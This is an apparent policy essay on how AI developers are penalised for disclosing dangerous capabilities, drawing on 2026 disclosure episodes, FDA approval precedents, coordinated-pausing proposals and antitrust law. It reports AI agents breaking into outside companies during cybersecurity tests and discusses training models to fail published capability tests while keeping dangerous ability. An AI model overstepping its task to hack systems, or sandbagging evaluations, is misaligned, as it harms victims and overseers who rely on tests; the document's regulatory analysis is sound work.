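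The public learned of the discoveries in pieces. On 30 November, Anthropic published papers on a theoretical attack against post-quantum cryptography, the newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers. On 2 December, the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move to the same methods immediately. It also mentioned that AI companies had come forward "to responsibly disclose" discoveries (Hale, 2026, *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). Many people thought the two sets of findings were the same. Neither the companies nor the government named the affected standards, and without that information, speculation grew increasingly dire (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). Bitcoin fell below $52,000 that week.

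Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement on 5 December to calm concerns. They said their researchers had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, had reported them promptly, and had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but announced no pause, arguing that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

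The companies are withholding the dates, so outsiders cannot tell which of them found or reported a weakness first. The joint statement therefore worked much like simultaneous disclosure, and both companies got the press attention. The reported request also went to both, so being first cannot explain it. The danger of the work is a better explanation. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the research and use it to make progress on breaking encryption.

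Disclosure still mattered, because the government could hardly ask a company to stop research it didn't know about. If a third developer had found the same weaknesses and kept quiet, it would have received no request and could have carried on while the two that reported held back, unless the NSA had discovered the work through its own examination of unreleased models. If the request was real, it therefore burdened companies for reporting, as an individual trigger does.

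It is less clear how much of the burden the companies chose. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems that might break cryptography. Faisal dates the instruction to mid-November and adds that Chen feared a breakthrough could "melt the internet." The NSA's reported request came around the same time. Chen may have been carrying it out, or he may have reached the same conclusion on his own, in which case the request made OpenAI give up little that it wasn't already prepared to.

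In exchange, the companies gained influence over a national security announcement and public praise from the people who oversee them. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the White House circulated their statement with one from the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, who called cooperation between the companies and the government essential. Independent confirmation also protected the companies from accusations of exaggeration. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told the Financial Times that the discovery was new and valid.

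Rivals also learned, even without the methods, that AI can find weaknesses in the mathematics of some current cryptography and that the post-quantum standards do not share those weaknesses, which narrows the search. In Ding's model of safety warnings, such news can persuade a competitor to speed up. Nobody has shown that any competitor sped up in this case, but only days have passed since the announcement.

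### The European Commission's inquiries

The third episode began in July, when OpenAI disclosed an accident, the break-in at Hugging Face described earlier. Days later, on 30 July, Anthropic said that some of its Claude models had broken into three companies during cybersecurity tests. By the next day, the European Commission was in talks with both developers, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, published on a little-known news site, quotes a Commission official as saying that both developers had informed the Commission before the incidents became public.

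The first regulatory step that followed covered far more than those two companies. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that by 26 August the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, after incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. It then narrowed its attention to OpenAI and Anthropic, and in October a senior Commission official confirmed requests to both about security, external evaluation and monitoring. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which recounts Euronews' reporting, the Commission had judged the documents that the two companies volunteered to be insufficient.

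On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the Commission's response that it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the answers. About four months after the disclosures, the companies had had to answer the Commission's questions and faced a possible fine, but the Commission had not penalized them.

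The conduct explains most of this. A regulator would probably ask questions after AI agents broke into other companies, whoever reported it. Going first seems to have made little difference to the Commission, since OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed days apart and received the same treatment at each stage. The order may have mattered more for publicity. Anthropic's announcement was less of a shock because the public already knew that such accidents could happen at a leading developer.

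Staying silent was also risky. An organisation can detect a break-in and trace it to the source, so a developer that hid one would risk having the victim announce it instead. In the reporting condition, the chance of discovery, p, is much higher for an attack on an outsider than for a test result that only the developer's staff have seen. The episode is therefore weak evidence of whether developers would report a threshold crossing inside their own laboratories.

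Meta offers a partial comparison. The Commission's August requests also followed from an incident involving Meta's models, but the reports of planned investigations name only OpenAI and Anthropic. If Meta disclosed less about an equally serious incident, that would suggest that candour attracts investigators. If its incident was milder, the Commission was simply pursuing the worst cases. Deciding between these explanations would require comparing the incidents and what each company told the Commission.

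In late August OpenAI published a report acknowledging that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted. Other developers can learn from that admission, but investigators and opposing lawyers can also use it. The legal risk is harder to judge because the EU's AI Act exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers incidents that happened during tests. Stanciuc reports that, according to people familiar with the matter, such incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission prevails on that point, companies will learn that voluntarily disclosing a failed test can lead to a fine. They may still conclude that disclosure helped them if the Commission treats it as cooperation when setting the fine.

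### Disclosures that nobody saw

All three episodes come from a public record that leaves out the cases where the penalty deterred disclosure. Suppose developers make ten dangerous discoveries in a year. Reporting would do them little harm in four cases and serious harm in the other six, so they report only the four. The penalty then looks small in every public case, even though it has suppressed most of the reports. Anthropic's apparently mild treatment in April is consistent both with generally low penalties and with developers disclosing only when they expect to benefit overall.

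Some disclosures also happen in private. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and occasionally delays them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. These cases would be better evidence than the three above because the government restrains a model before release. But outsiders don't know which models were involved, so they can't tell whether the developers had volunteered the dangers, whether rivals were treated equally, or how long the delays lasted.

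The same two companies appear in every episode, so the record provides less evidence than three independent trials would. Both were preparing to go public for much of the period and had to reassure governments and investors at once, which gave them unusual reasons to look responsible. They were also large enough to absorb a delay. Anthropic could sell other models for 63 days, but a smaller developer with a single product might have run short of money.

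No law in these episodes required a hold after a developer reported a capability, so the episodes don't directly test the rule that Alder faces. They are better evidence of how officials, customers and the press react to disclosure, but the full consequences aren't known yet. The Commission has not decided whether to investigate, and the dispute over the NSA's request is only days old.

A change in what developers are willing to report would be stronger evidence of a first-mover penalty than the harm they have suffered so far. Anthropic described its cryptographic findings in detail in July and withheld its methods in December. This doesn't show that a year of scrutiny made the company more guarded, because the later weaknesses affect cryptography in daily use. A careful company would have kept those methods secret even if it expected only thanks.

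## Writing requirements before anyone reaches the threshold

Part of the first-mover penalty arises because the regulator is still working out its requirements. During Alder's hold, officials may still be choosing the tests and deciding which safeguards are good enough, and they will have done most of that work by the time Birch crosses the threshold. A regulator can remove much of this difference by publishing the tests, the required safeguards and the maximum length of the review before any developer crosses.

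### The delay for pioneers in medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve high-risk medical devices, such as pacemakers and replacement heart valves, before companies can sell them. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, asked whether the first device of its kind takes longer to win approval than those that follow. An earlier version in her dissertation, *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (Stern, 2014), describes the data, which cover 847 devices that companies submitted between 1977 and 2007 and that the FDA later approved. The agency sorts devices by design and use into narrow categories called product codes, and these devices belonged to 249 of them.

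Stern compared the pioneer in each category with the first follower to apply after the pioneer's approval. Unlike a rival that applied during the pioneer's review, that follower could see what the FDA had accepted. She adjusted for the medical specialty, the company and its experience with the FDA, the year, and any expedited review. Pioneers spent 7.2 months, or 34 per cent, longer under review. Among the first four devices in a category, only the pioneer had a statistically significant delay.

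Stern calculated the cost of the delay from a survey estimate that bringing a high-risk device to market costs $94 million on average. Tying up that money for another 7.2 months, when investors expect 11.5 per cent a year, costs a company about $6.7 million, or 7 per cent of the total. This assumes the company has already spent the whole sum when the review begins, but it leaves out lost sales. In the dissertation, Stern put those at about 8 per cent of a device's lifetime revenue, based on the share of one large manufacturer's revenue that came from products less than three years old. That figure is rougher, because a company's income from recent products may not match what a single device earns in its first three years.

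Small companies may find such a cost harder to bear. Among makers of heart and circulation devices, Stern counted private companies with annual revenue of no more than $500 million and no larger parent company. They made up 7 to 17 per cent of pioneers and 14 to 23 per cent of followers, depending on how strictly she applied the definition. Their share was lower among pioneers under all three of her definitions, but the difference was never statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Small companies might also avoid going first for other reasons, such as the cost of the first clinical trials.

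The delay does not seem to arise only because officials need time to understand an unfamiliar technology. Stern could test this because the FDA sometimes opens a new product code for a modest change in design. For example, it approved the first implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms with electrical pulses, in the 1980s, and later created new codes for models with changes such as a second electrode. The first device in a new code still took longer, although the FDA already knew the technology. When Stern accounted for both kinds of novelty at once, being first in a product code added 5 to 7 months, while being the first of a broad type, such as the first defibrillator, had no measurable effect. The second result is weak because she had only eight broad types to work with, and it is compatible with anything from a 12-month reduction to a 10-month increase.

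Unclear requirements seem to matter more. Stern examined four FDA documents on how the agency would judge particular heart devices, including stents, the small tubes that hold an artery open.

| Device | Average review before the guidance | Average review after it |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-coated stents | 15.4 months | 8.8 months |
| Other stents | 13.5 months | 8.0 months |
| Heart valves | 11.8 months | 9.0 months |
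| Catheters that treat abnormal heart rhythms | 14.3 months | 9.4 months |

Review times fell by about 6.1 months, or 41 per cent, compared with similar devices for which the FDA published no guidance. Only 15 of the 64 applications came after the guidance, so a few unusually quick reviews could have greatly affected the estimate.

The timing of the FDA's guidance also matters for applying this to AI. The FDA received its first application for a drug-coated stent in 2002 and published its criteria in 2008, after five applications and four approvals. The other documents also came after several approvals. By then, officials had learned from the pioneers what to ask for, so the study doesn't show that guidance written before the first application would save as much time. But reviews were still shorter after guidance when Stern left out the first two devices in each group, which suggests that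 writing the criteria down helped even after the FDA had some experience.

### Why the first drugs get through faster

Drugs show the opposite pattern. In *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation*, Carpenter, Moffitt and colleagues (2010) studied 1,080 new drugs submitted to the FDA between 1950 and 2006 and later approved. The later a drug entered the market for its disease, the longer its approval took. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of a drug's order of entry was associated with 3.6 more months of approval time. Stern also found longer reviews for later entrants among 693 drugs from 1977 to 2007, with each later place in the order adding about 2 per cent to the review time.

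One possible reason is that established companies influence the regulator to keep out newcomers. Another is that patients with no treatment press much harder for the first drug than for the fifth. Carpenter and colleagues favour the second explanation because differences between diseases accounted for much of the pattern, while differences between companies did not.

*Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) shows mathematically how pressure from patients could produce this result even if the regulator has no favourites. An approval is hard to withdraw, so the regulator keeps studying a drug for as long as the extra information is worth the delay. Pressure from patients makes delay less attractive to the regulator, which then decides sooner. Once a treatment is on sale, the pressure eases, so a later drug can take longer to approve even if it is better.

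Stern argues that the FDA also wants to approve early devices quickly, but that its uncertainty about how to judge them outweighs that wish. A drug application has a standard structure, usually with three stages of clinical trials. Evidence for a device can take many forms, since no single kind of trial suits both pacemakers and breast implants. She cites Acorn Cardiovascular, which made a device to shrink enlarged hearts and believed in 2002 that it was close to approval. The FDA instead recommended a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost the company $30 million.

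The FDA's *Medical Device Pre-Market Programs* attributes slow device reviews to insufficient guidance, but also to inadequate training, inconsistent demands for data, poor applications from industry, and staff turnover almost double that of the agency's drug and biologics centres. These other problems could explain Stern's result only if they slow pioneers more than the next applicant in the same category, and some probably do. A new reviewer can consult the first device's file when reviewing the second, and the second company can model its application on a successful one. Selection could also contribute, because Stern's data include only approved devices. If companies abandon the more troublesome follow-on products before approval, the remaining ones will look fast.

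An AI capability threshold is more like the device case. Cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research need different tests, and developers have no standard application to fill in. No group needs the first model that can attack a well-defended network the way dying patients need a treatment, although companies that want to find their own security flaws may press for its release. Without preparation, the first AI review will therefore probably take longer than the second, and the delay would shorten the first developer's lead.

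### How pioneers and followers share the cost

The rules for moderate-risk medical devices let followers benefit from a pioneer's work almost immediately. A company can usually get such a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called a predicate. A new kind of device has no predicate, and the FDA used to put it in the high-risk class automatically, however harmless it was. In 1997 Congress created the De Novo route, which allows the FDA to classify a new device according to its risk. If the FDA grants a company's De Novo request, the company can sell the device, the FDA creates a category for that type of device, and later applicants can use the device as their predicate.

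The category comes with conditions that later products must also meet, so the first company does much of the work of showing what a safe product of that type requires. Medical AI products already use this route. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* gives the example of software that detects lesions during a colonoscopy, for which the FDA published special controls.

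*Beyond the 510(k)* (Aboy, Crespo and Stern, 2024) examined all 374 De Novo requests up to August 2023. The FDA took 338 days on average to decide them, compared with 150 days for devices that relied on a predicate. The 188-day gap is only a rough measure of the pioneer's disadvantage, because the two groups contain different products. Followers may also avoid clinical trials, and they can rely on the pioneer's classification as soon as the FDA grants it.

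Companies use the route anyway. They made no more than ten requests a year until 2012, when Congress stopped requiring them to fail an ordinary equivalence review first. From 2013 to 2022 they made more than 20 a year. Aboy and colleagues link the 2017 peak of 40 requests to guidance that the FDA published on 30 October that year, but companies had probably submitted most of those requests by then. The 2012 change is a more convincing cause of the increase.

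The company that gets the first product classified can also benefit when it releases later ones. The FDA approved Apple's electrocardiogram app for its watch in about a month, and five later products used the app as their predicate, three from Apple, one from Samsung and one from Fitbit. A company that expects to release a series of similar products has more reason to pay for the first classification than a company with only one.

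Drug law protects the pioneer for longer. A full application for a new drug can cost more than $1 billion, while a generic copy that relies on the pioneer's research may cost only a few million. Under data exclusivity rules, a generic company generally has to wait five years after the pioneer's approval to apply. For biological drugs, which come from living cells, the FDA cannot approve a copy through the cheaper route for twelve years.

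Lietzan (2016), in *The Myths of Data Exclusivity*, argues that this period, usually described as a government-granted monopoly, is simply the time when every applicant has to meet the same requirements. Patents permitting, a rival may sell the same drug during those years if it submits its own full evidence or pays another company for the right to rely on that company's research. In practice, exclusivity still protects the pioneer, since few rivals will spend $1 billion to copy a drug when they can wait and spend a few million. Her description identifies two separate policies that an AI regulator could adopt: holding followers to the same standard as the pioneer, and letting them pay to use its evidence.

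The FDA can also reduce the pioneer's costs before the company applies for approval. Since 2012, companies have been able to request Breakthrough Therapy designation for a drug if they have early evidence that it substantially improves on existing treatments for a serious condition. Senior FDA staff then advise the company on trial design, including which patients to study, what to measure and what to compare the drug with, but the standard for approval stays the same.

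*Regulatory Incentives for Innovation* (Chandra, Kao and colleagues, 2026) found that designation shortened clinical development by 23 per cent. The 2022 working paper used statistical matching to find similar drugs from before the programme began, then compared changes over time in drugs that did and did not fit the programme's criteria. Designated drugs spent an average of 32.9 months in the last phase of trials, so a 23 per cent saving on a phase of that length would be about seven and a half months. The companies with the least experience gained the most, and their trials became simpler.

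Chandra and colleagues also checked whether designated drugs were less safe. They counted reports of harm per patient, because a popular drug will produce more reports than a rarely used one even if it is no more dangerous. Designated drugs did no worse than the matched drugs. This is reassuring, though reports of harm are an incomplete record, and one of the four researchers worked at the FDA. The agency received no extra money for the programme, so the advice probably took senior staff away from other products.

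### What an AI regulator should do in advance

The regulator should keep its requirements one threshold ahead. When the first model crosses the current threshold, the requirements for the next one should already be public. OpenAI was still working out its requirements when Astra reached the Critical cyber level. For a threshold such as breaking into a well-defended network, the published document should state:

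- who the attacker is and what harm the rule is meant to prevent;
- the kind of practice network, the number of attempts, the token budget and the result that counts as a crossing;
- how well the safeguards have to hold up, and against how much effort to defeat them;
- what the developer has to submit, who will judge it and what they may decide;
- how long the review can last and what happens when the time runs out.

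The FDA learned what to put in its guidance by reviewing real products. An AI regulator that writes its requirements early won't have that experience, but it can get some by rehearsing. Alder, Birch and Cedar could each lend it an existing model that falls short of the threshold, and officials could run the whole review on them, from the first test to the final decision. A rehearsal would reveal missing documents, tests that take too long and disagreements about the pass mark, without delaying Alder's new model. It would not reveal dangers that appear only in stronger models, so the requirements would still need revision after the first real review.

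Developers also need a way to ask questions before they cross the threshold. In a process modelled on Breakthrough, a senior official would discuss the planned tests and safeguards with a developer while its model was still in training. The official would give written answers, which the regulator would follow unless new evidence emerged. Asking for advice must not start a hold, or developers will avoid the meetings. The regulator should publish the general part of each answer, with details of the model removed, so that the advice doesn't favour whichever developer has the best access to officials.

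Publication matters because competitors may not pick up this knowledge on their own. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2023) studied device types for which the FDA had relaxed its requirements and found that companies with little regulatory experience gained the most. He infers that knowledge of how to get through a review tends to stay with the company that acquired it. If that is also true in AI, part of what Alder learns from its first review will help it with its next model but do little for Birch unless the regulator publishes it.

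A maximum review time makes the cost of reporting predictable. Suppose Alder serves the hold alone and expects an open-ended review to last 90 days instead of 60. Its expected cost of reporting rises from $600 million to $900 million. With a 30 per cent chance of discovery, the smallest fine that would make reporting worthwhile rises from $1,400 million to $2,100 million. A credible limit of 60 days would avoid that increase without changing the safety standard.

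The FDA aims to finish a standard drug review in ten months and a priority review in six. AI reviews would have to be much shorter, but they would also need rules for pauses and missed deadlines. The clock should stop while the developer owes the regulator documents, so that nobody can win approval by stalling. If time runs out, the case should go to a named senior official who has to approve, refuse or grant one short extension with written reasons. Automatic approval could release a dangerous model because the regulator was short of staff, while automatic refusal would give a hesitant regulator no reason to finish.

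Finally, the regulator can pay for safety work that others can use. In the earlier example, Alder spent $100 million on safeguards that Birch could copy for $20 million. If Birch paid Alder $40 million to use the work, each would spend $60 million in total. If Cedar used it too, payments of about $27 million from each follower would bring all three developers' costs to about $47 million. That is less than half of what each follower would spend starting from nothing, and Alder would no longer lose by going first.

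This approach borrows from drug law the right to rely on another company's research, but with two changes. First, the payment should cover test methods, attack scenarios and safeguard designs, while each developer still tests its own model. A generic drug has the same active ingredient as the original, so evidence about one applies to the other. Birch's model is a different product from Alder's, so a test showing that Alder's filters work is little evidence that Birch's do. Second, followers should not have to wait as they do under drug exclusivity, because nobody benefits if Birch has to use worse safeguards for five years. Birch should be able to use the method immediately, and the regulator can settle the payment later.

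### How advance requirements can fail

**The requirements may miss the real danger.** Officials who write about a capability before anyone has it will have to guess how people will misuse it. They might test for attacks on company networks when the more serious threat turns out to be attacks on the software those companies all buy. A developer that meets every published requirement could then release a dangerous model with official approval. Weak precedents can also spread to later products in the device system, where manufacturers can use predicates with questionable safety records, according to research cited by Aboy and colleagues. Similarly, if every AI developer copies the first approved safeguard, an attacker who defeats it at one company may be able to defeat it at the others.

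The regulator therefore needs the power to ask for more when it finds a danger that the document does not cover. That power brings back some of the uncertainty that publication removed, and the first developer is the most likely to face a surprise demand. To limit that risk, the regulator should have to name the new evidence and explain why the published tests miss it. It should also apply the new demand to later developers, so that Alder does not face a stricter standard than Birch.

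Revisions should also loosen requirements where experience justifies it. After observing a type of device in use, the FDA can move the whole type to a class with lighter requirements. In a later version of his paper, Rogers (2025) finds that such changes brought more and better inventions, more new companies and lower prices for medical procedures, without an increase in severe harm. This supports starting with strict requirements and relaxing them with experience, though the evidence covers only established types that the FDA chose to relax. Relaxing requirements also means that later entrants face lighter ones than pioneers did. A regulator should accept that difference if experience has shown that the original requirement was unnecessary, because making followers repeat useless work would protect nobody.

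**Developers may train their models towards the tests.** If Alder knows the exact questions, it can teach its model to fail them while leaving most of the dangerous ability in place. It can also train its safeguards to block the published attacks and little else. The regulator can publish the type of test, a set of examples and the pass mark, but keep the tasks themselves secret and replace them regularly. It can then compare results on the published examples and the secret tasks. If Alder's safeguards stop 98 per cent of the published attacks but only 70 per cent of similar unseen ones, the published score is a poor guide to how they will perform after release.

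Secret tasks also have a drawback, because Alder cannot check in advance that it will pass. Outside testers could reduce this uncertainty by running a confidential trial test during the consultation, using tasks that they then retire. The first developer should not get more trials than the next, since the extra practice would itself be an advantage.

**A deadline may rush the reviewers.** In Carpenter's model of drug approval, waiting gives officials more information, and a fixed deadline ends the wait even if they are still unsure. Chandra and colleagues cite some studies of actual drugs that link shorter reviews to more reports of harm and others that find no link. Their own results are about early advice, which can save time by improving the trials before the review begins, so they are not evidence that officials can safely review the same application faster.

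A regulator should set its time limit for reviews after rehearsing them and measuring how long they take. It should have enough staff to review more than one model at once, because developers may cross the threshold at about the same time. It should also allow more time for a model that the developer plans to let anyone download, because nobody can recall the copies after a mistake.

The comparison with drugs is weakest on **internal use**. A company cannot lawfully sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it, and an unsold drug earns nothing, so a pioneer that dislikes the review must either go through it or give up the market. An AI developer can use an unreviewed model internally, and a slow or unpredictable review makes this more attractive. Stern's pioneers had to wait through their 7.2 months, but Alder could use its model internally during a review, or never apply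 for one.

The FDA also learns about a drug long before anyone applies to sell it, because a company typically has to file an application before testing the drug on people. An AI regulator could require a similar early filing before a developer uses a model internally for specified purposes, such as automated AI research or work with access to the company's most sensitive systems. The filing could be short, and it need not start a hold unless tests indicate that the model has crossed the threshold. Requirements written in advance but applied only at release would make the first public review quicker and fairer, but officials would not learn about models that are never released.

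## Choosing whether one crossing binds the whole sector

Publishing requirements in advance makes the first review shorter and fairer, but a drafter still has to decide which developers must go through it. When Alder reports a crossing, an individual trigger binds only Alder, while a sector-wide trigger also binds Birch and Cedar. A drafter can also impose the same duties on all large developers from the start, so that Alder's report changes little.

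In the earlier example, a 60-day hold costs Alder $600 million if only Alder has to pause, and $180 million if each developer pauses after its own crossing. A sector-wide trigger that stops all development for those 60 days also costs Alder $180 million, because Birch's release moves from day 90 to day 150 and Alder keeps its 90-day lead. Stopping rivals early is therefore no fairer to Alder than making each of them pause later. If the stop covers only releases, it doesn't help Alder, because Birch had nothing to release during those 60 days.

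The better reason for a sector-wide trigger is that it is harder to avoid. If a hold binds Birch only once someone establishes that Birch itself has crossed, Birch can delay the hold by not testing. Under a sector-wide trigger, Alder's report could oblige Birch to test immediately.

### Covering large developers before anyone crosses

Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer the third design. A developer meets their $1 billion threshold if it spent that much in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one, so a fast-growing company is covered before the end of its first year of spending at that level.

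A covered developer might have to disclose at regular intervals whether it has found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any of its models, and how it tested for them. Between these reports, it might also have to disclose any decision likely to greatly increase capability or substantially increase the risk of severe harm. Alder, Birch and Cedar would all answer the same questions on the same dates. Failing to report would itself be a breach, so a developer could not avoid the duty by leaving a dangerous model untested and unreported.

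One objection is that a company could split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier. Another objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers well below the spending line. A company that spends $200 million a year could eventually train a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a separate regime might cover such developers if there are few enough of them, but admit they have no very good answer.

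Developer size also can't determine when a hold begins, because a regulator can't keep every large developer on hold permanently. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law might cautiously impose extra requirements on any developer whose model clearly shows highly dangerous capabilities. A drafter can therefore use size to decide who must test and report, and capability to decide who must stop.

### How coordinated pausing works

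The most detailed sector-wide trigger comes from *Coordinated Pausing*, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett published in 2023. Applied to Alder, it has five steps:

1. Alder or an outside auditor tests its model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If the model fails, Alder stops training and releasing that model and similar ones. It restricts access to similar models already on sale and stops publishing related research.
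3. Birch and Cedar learn of the result from Alder, a public announcement or a third party, and do the same with their own similar models.
4. Alder contains the model, investigates why it failed, makes it safer and adds controls, preferably with an outsider overseeing the work.
5. The developers resume once they reach a safety threshold, which may be stricter than the threshold that started the pause.

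The last step, resuming work, has a large effect on the first-mover penalty. Alaga and Schuett expect the other developers to want to resume before the one whose model failed. If each developer decides for itself, Birch could restart within days while Alder is still investigating, which would burden Alder much as an individual trigger does. One outside body should therefore decide when each developer may resume, using the same standard for all of them.

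The scheme also depends on which rival models count as "similar". Alaga and Schuett mention architecture, size, training data and computing power as possible criteria, but propose no measure or cut-off. None of these criteria measures danger directly, since a small model can have the same dangerous ability as a large one. Outsiders also may not know enough about either model's design to compare them.

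A test based on ability would be easier to defend. After Alder's crossing, Birch's model would count as similar unless Birch could show that it was clearly below the threshold on the same tests and with the same token budget. On the 32-step practice network described earlier, a model that never gets past step 10 could continue training, while one that regularly reaches step 28 would have to stop. Cedar, which is 180 days behind, would probably lose only the time needed to run the tests.

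Alaga and Schuett warn that during a pause on training large models, developers could keep improving their methods on small ones and then make a sudden leap when the pause ends. Some safety research also makes models more capable, so Alaga and Schuett suggest restricting the data and computing power available for it during a pause, though that would slow the research the pause is meant to allow.

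### False alarms and self-interested reports

A false alarm does far more harm when it stops everyone. Suppose eight developers each test a model, and each test has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly indicating a crossing. Under an individual trigger, each developer has a 5 per cent chance of stopping needlessly. A sector-wide trigger stops all eight if any of them has a false alarm, and the chance of that is 34 per cent. If a second team has to confirm each result, and its errors are equally rare and independent of the first team's, the chance falls to about 2 per cent.

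Requiring confirmation also misses more real crossings. If each test catches 90 per cent of them, only 81 per cent will be caught by both. A drafter can limit this loss by attaching different duties to each result. The first positive result would stop Alder and require its rivals to test. A rival would have to stop only if the result was confirmed and it could not show that its own model was below the threshold.

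Alaga and Schuett also warn that a leader might trigger a pause dishonestly to delay its competitors. In the running example, this could be profitable if Birch stops development for 60 days when Alder reports, and later has to serve its own 60-day hold after it crosses. Birch would then release on day 210 and Alder on day 60, so Alder's lead would grow from 90 days to 150. At $7 million a day, the extra 60 days of lead are worth $420 million, while releasing 60 days late costs Alder $180 million. Alder would gain $240 million overall, so it could profit from reporting a crossing that had not happened.

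A regulator can remove most of that profit by deducting the days Birch has already stopped from Birch's own hold. It should also repeat Alder's tests before stopping any other developer. Alaga and Schuett propose publishing how developers run their tests and protecting whistleblowers, since a false report would probably require several teams to cooperate.

A trailing developer may want a pause too, to gain time to catch up. Alaga and Schuett see this risk where auditors use different tests, since the developer could pick an auditor that finds danger easily. In their scheme, every new failure can start another pause. If Cedar crossed on day 180, its failure could take Alder's and Birch's models off the market even though both had passed review. The rule should exempt models that have met the safety threshold, unless Cedar's case reveals a danger that the earlier reviews missed.

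### Why companies cannot safely arrange this themselves

*Coordinated Pausing* describes four versions of the scheme, which differ in what makes a developer stop. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines each version under American antitrust law.

| Version | What makes developers stop | Who checks | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers | Low, if each company decides alone |
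| Pausing agreement | A contract between developers | The other developers | High |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer's contract with the same auditor | The auditor | Lower, but uncertain |
| Pausing requirement | The law | A regulator | None for obeying the law |

Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn a few types automatically, whatever the reasons for them. One of these types is an agreement to limit output, which a joint pause closely resembles. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) points out that the features that make a pause credible, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for leaving, also help prove that an agreement exists.

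Safety may not be an adequate defence even if a court agrees to weigh the benefits. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of antitrust law. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards AI because the possible harm is so large and would affect people who never bought the product. A company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation and triple damages.

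In September 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI after Amodei publicly called for a slowdown and the heads of rival companies publicly agreed on the same day. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege the companies illegally agreed to slow development. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. An allegation is weak evidence of what a court will decide, but the case shows that even public statements of support can lead to a lawsuit.

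Some companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for an antitrust exemption broad enough to permit a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for exemptions and new regulation at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

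Most antitrust experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but many wanted the antitrust agencies to explain what cooperation they would allow. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024. They began considering a replacement in February 2026, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment on Guidance* (2026). Guidance would help developers share test methods and incident reports. Company lawyers often block this sharing because the law is unclear, according to Just Security. Guidance would give less protection to a joint pause, because private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue.

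A statute solves more of the problem. Felstead thinks a legally required pause would not create antitrust liability, since a company that obeys the law is not conspiring with its rivals. Developers should report to the regulator rather than to one another, and the regulator should decide who stops and when they resume. If a state rather than Congress passes the law, the state should set the terms and supervise them itself. Courts generally do not shield private companies from antitrust liability just because a state has invited them to agree among themselves.

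### One diabetes drug and a duty for all new ones

Drug regulation offers a precedent for turning a problem with one company's product into a duty for its competitors. In 2007, Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski pooled 42 trials of GlaxoSmithKline's diabetes drug rosiglitazone and found 43 per cent higher odds of a heart attack among patients who took it. In December 2008, the FDA issued guidance asking the makers of all new type 2 diabetes drugs to show that their products did not unacceptably raise heart risk.

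The guidance set two thresholds for the risk ratio, which is the rate of serious heart problems among patients on the new drug divided by the rate in a comparison group. Before approval, a company had to show that the top of the ratio's 95 per cent confidence range was below 1.8. If the top was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company could generally sell the drug but had to run a further trial to show that the ratio was below 1.3. If the top was below 1.3, the company generally needed no further heart trial.

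The lower threshold was much more expensive to meet. If a drug has no effect on heart risk, a trial needs about 122 heart attacks, strokes or similar events to have a 90 per cent chance of ruling out a ratio of 1.8. It needs about 611 to have the same chance of ruling out a ratio of 1.3. If 2 per cent of patients have such an event each year, the larger trial has to follow about 10,000 patients for three years. Many companies ran trials of roughly that size, and the largest cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

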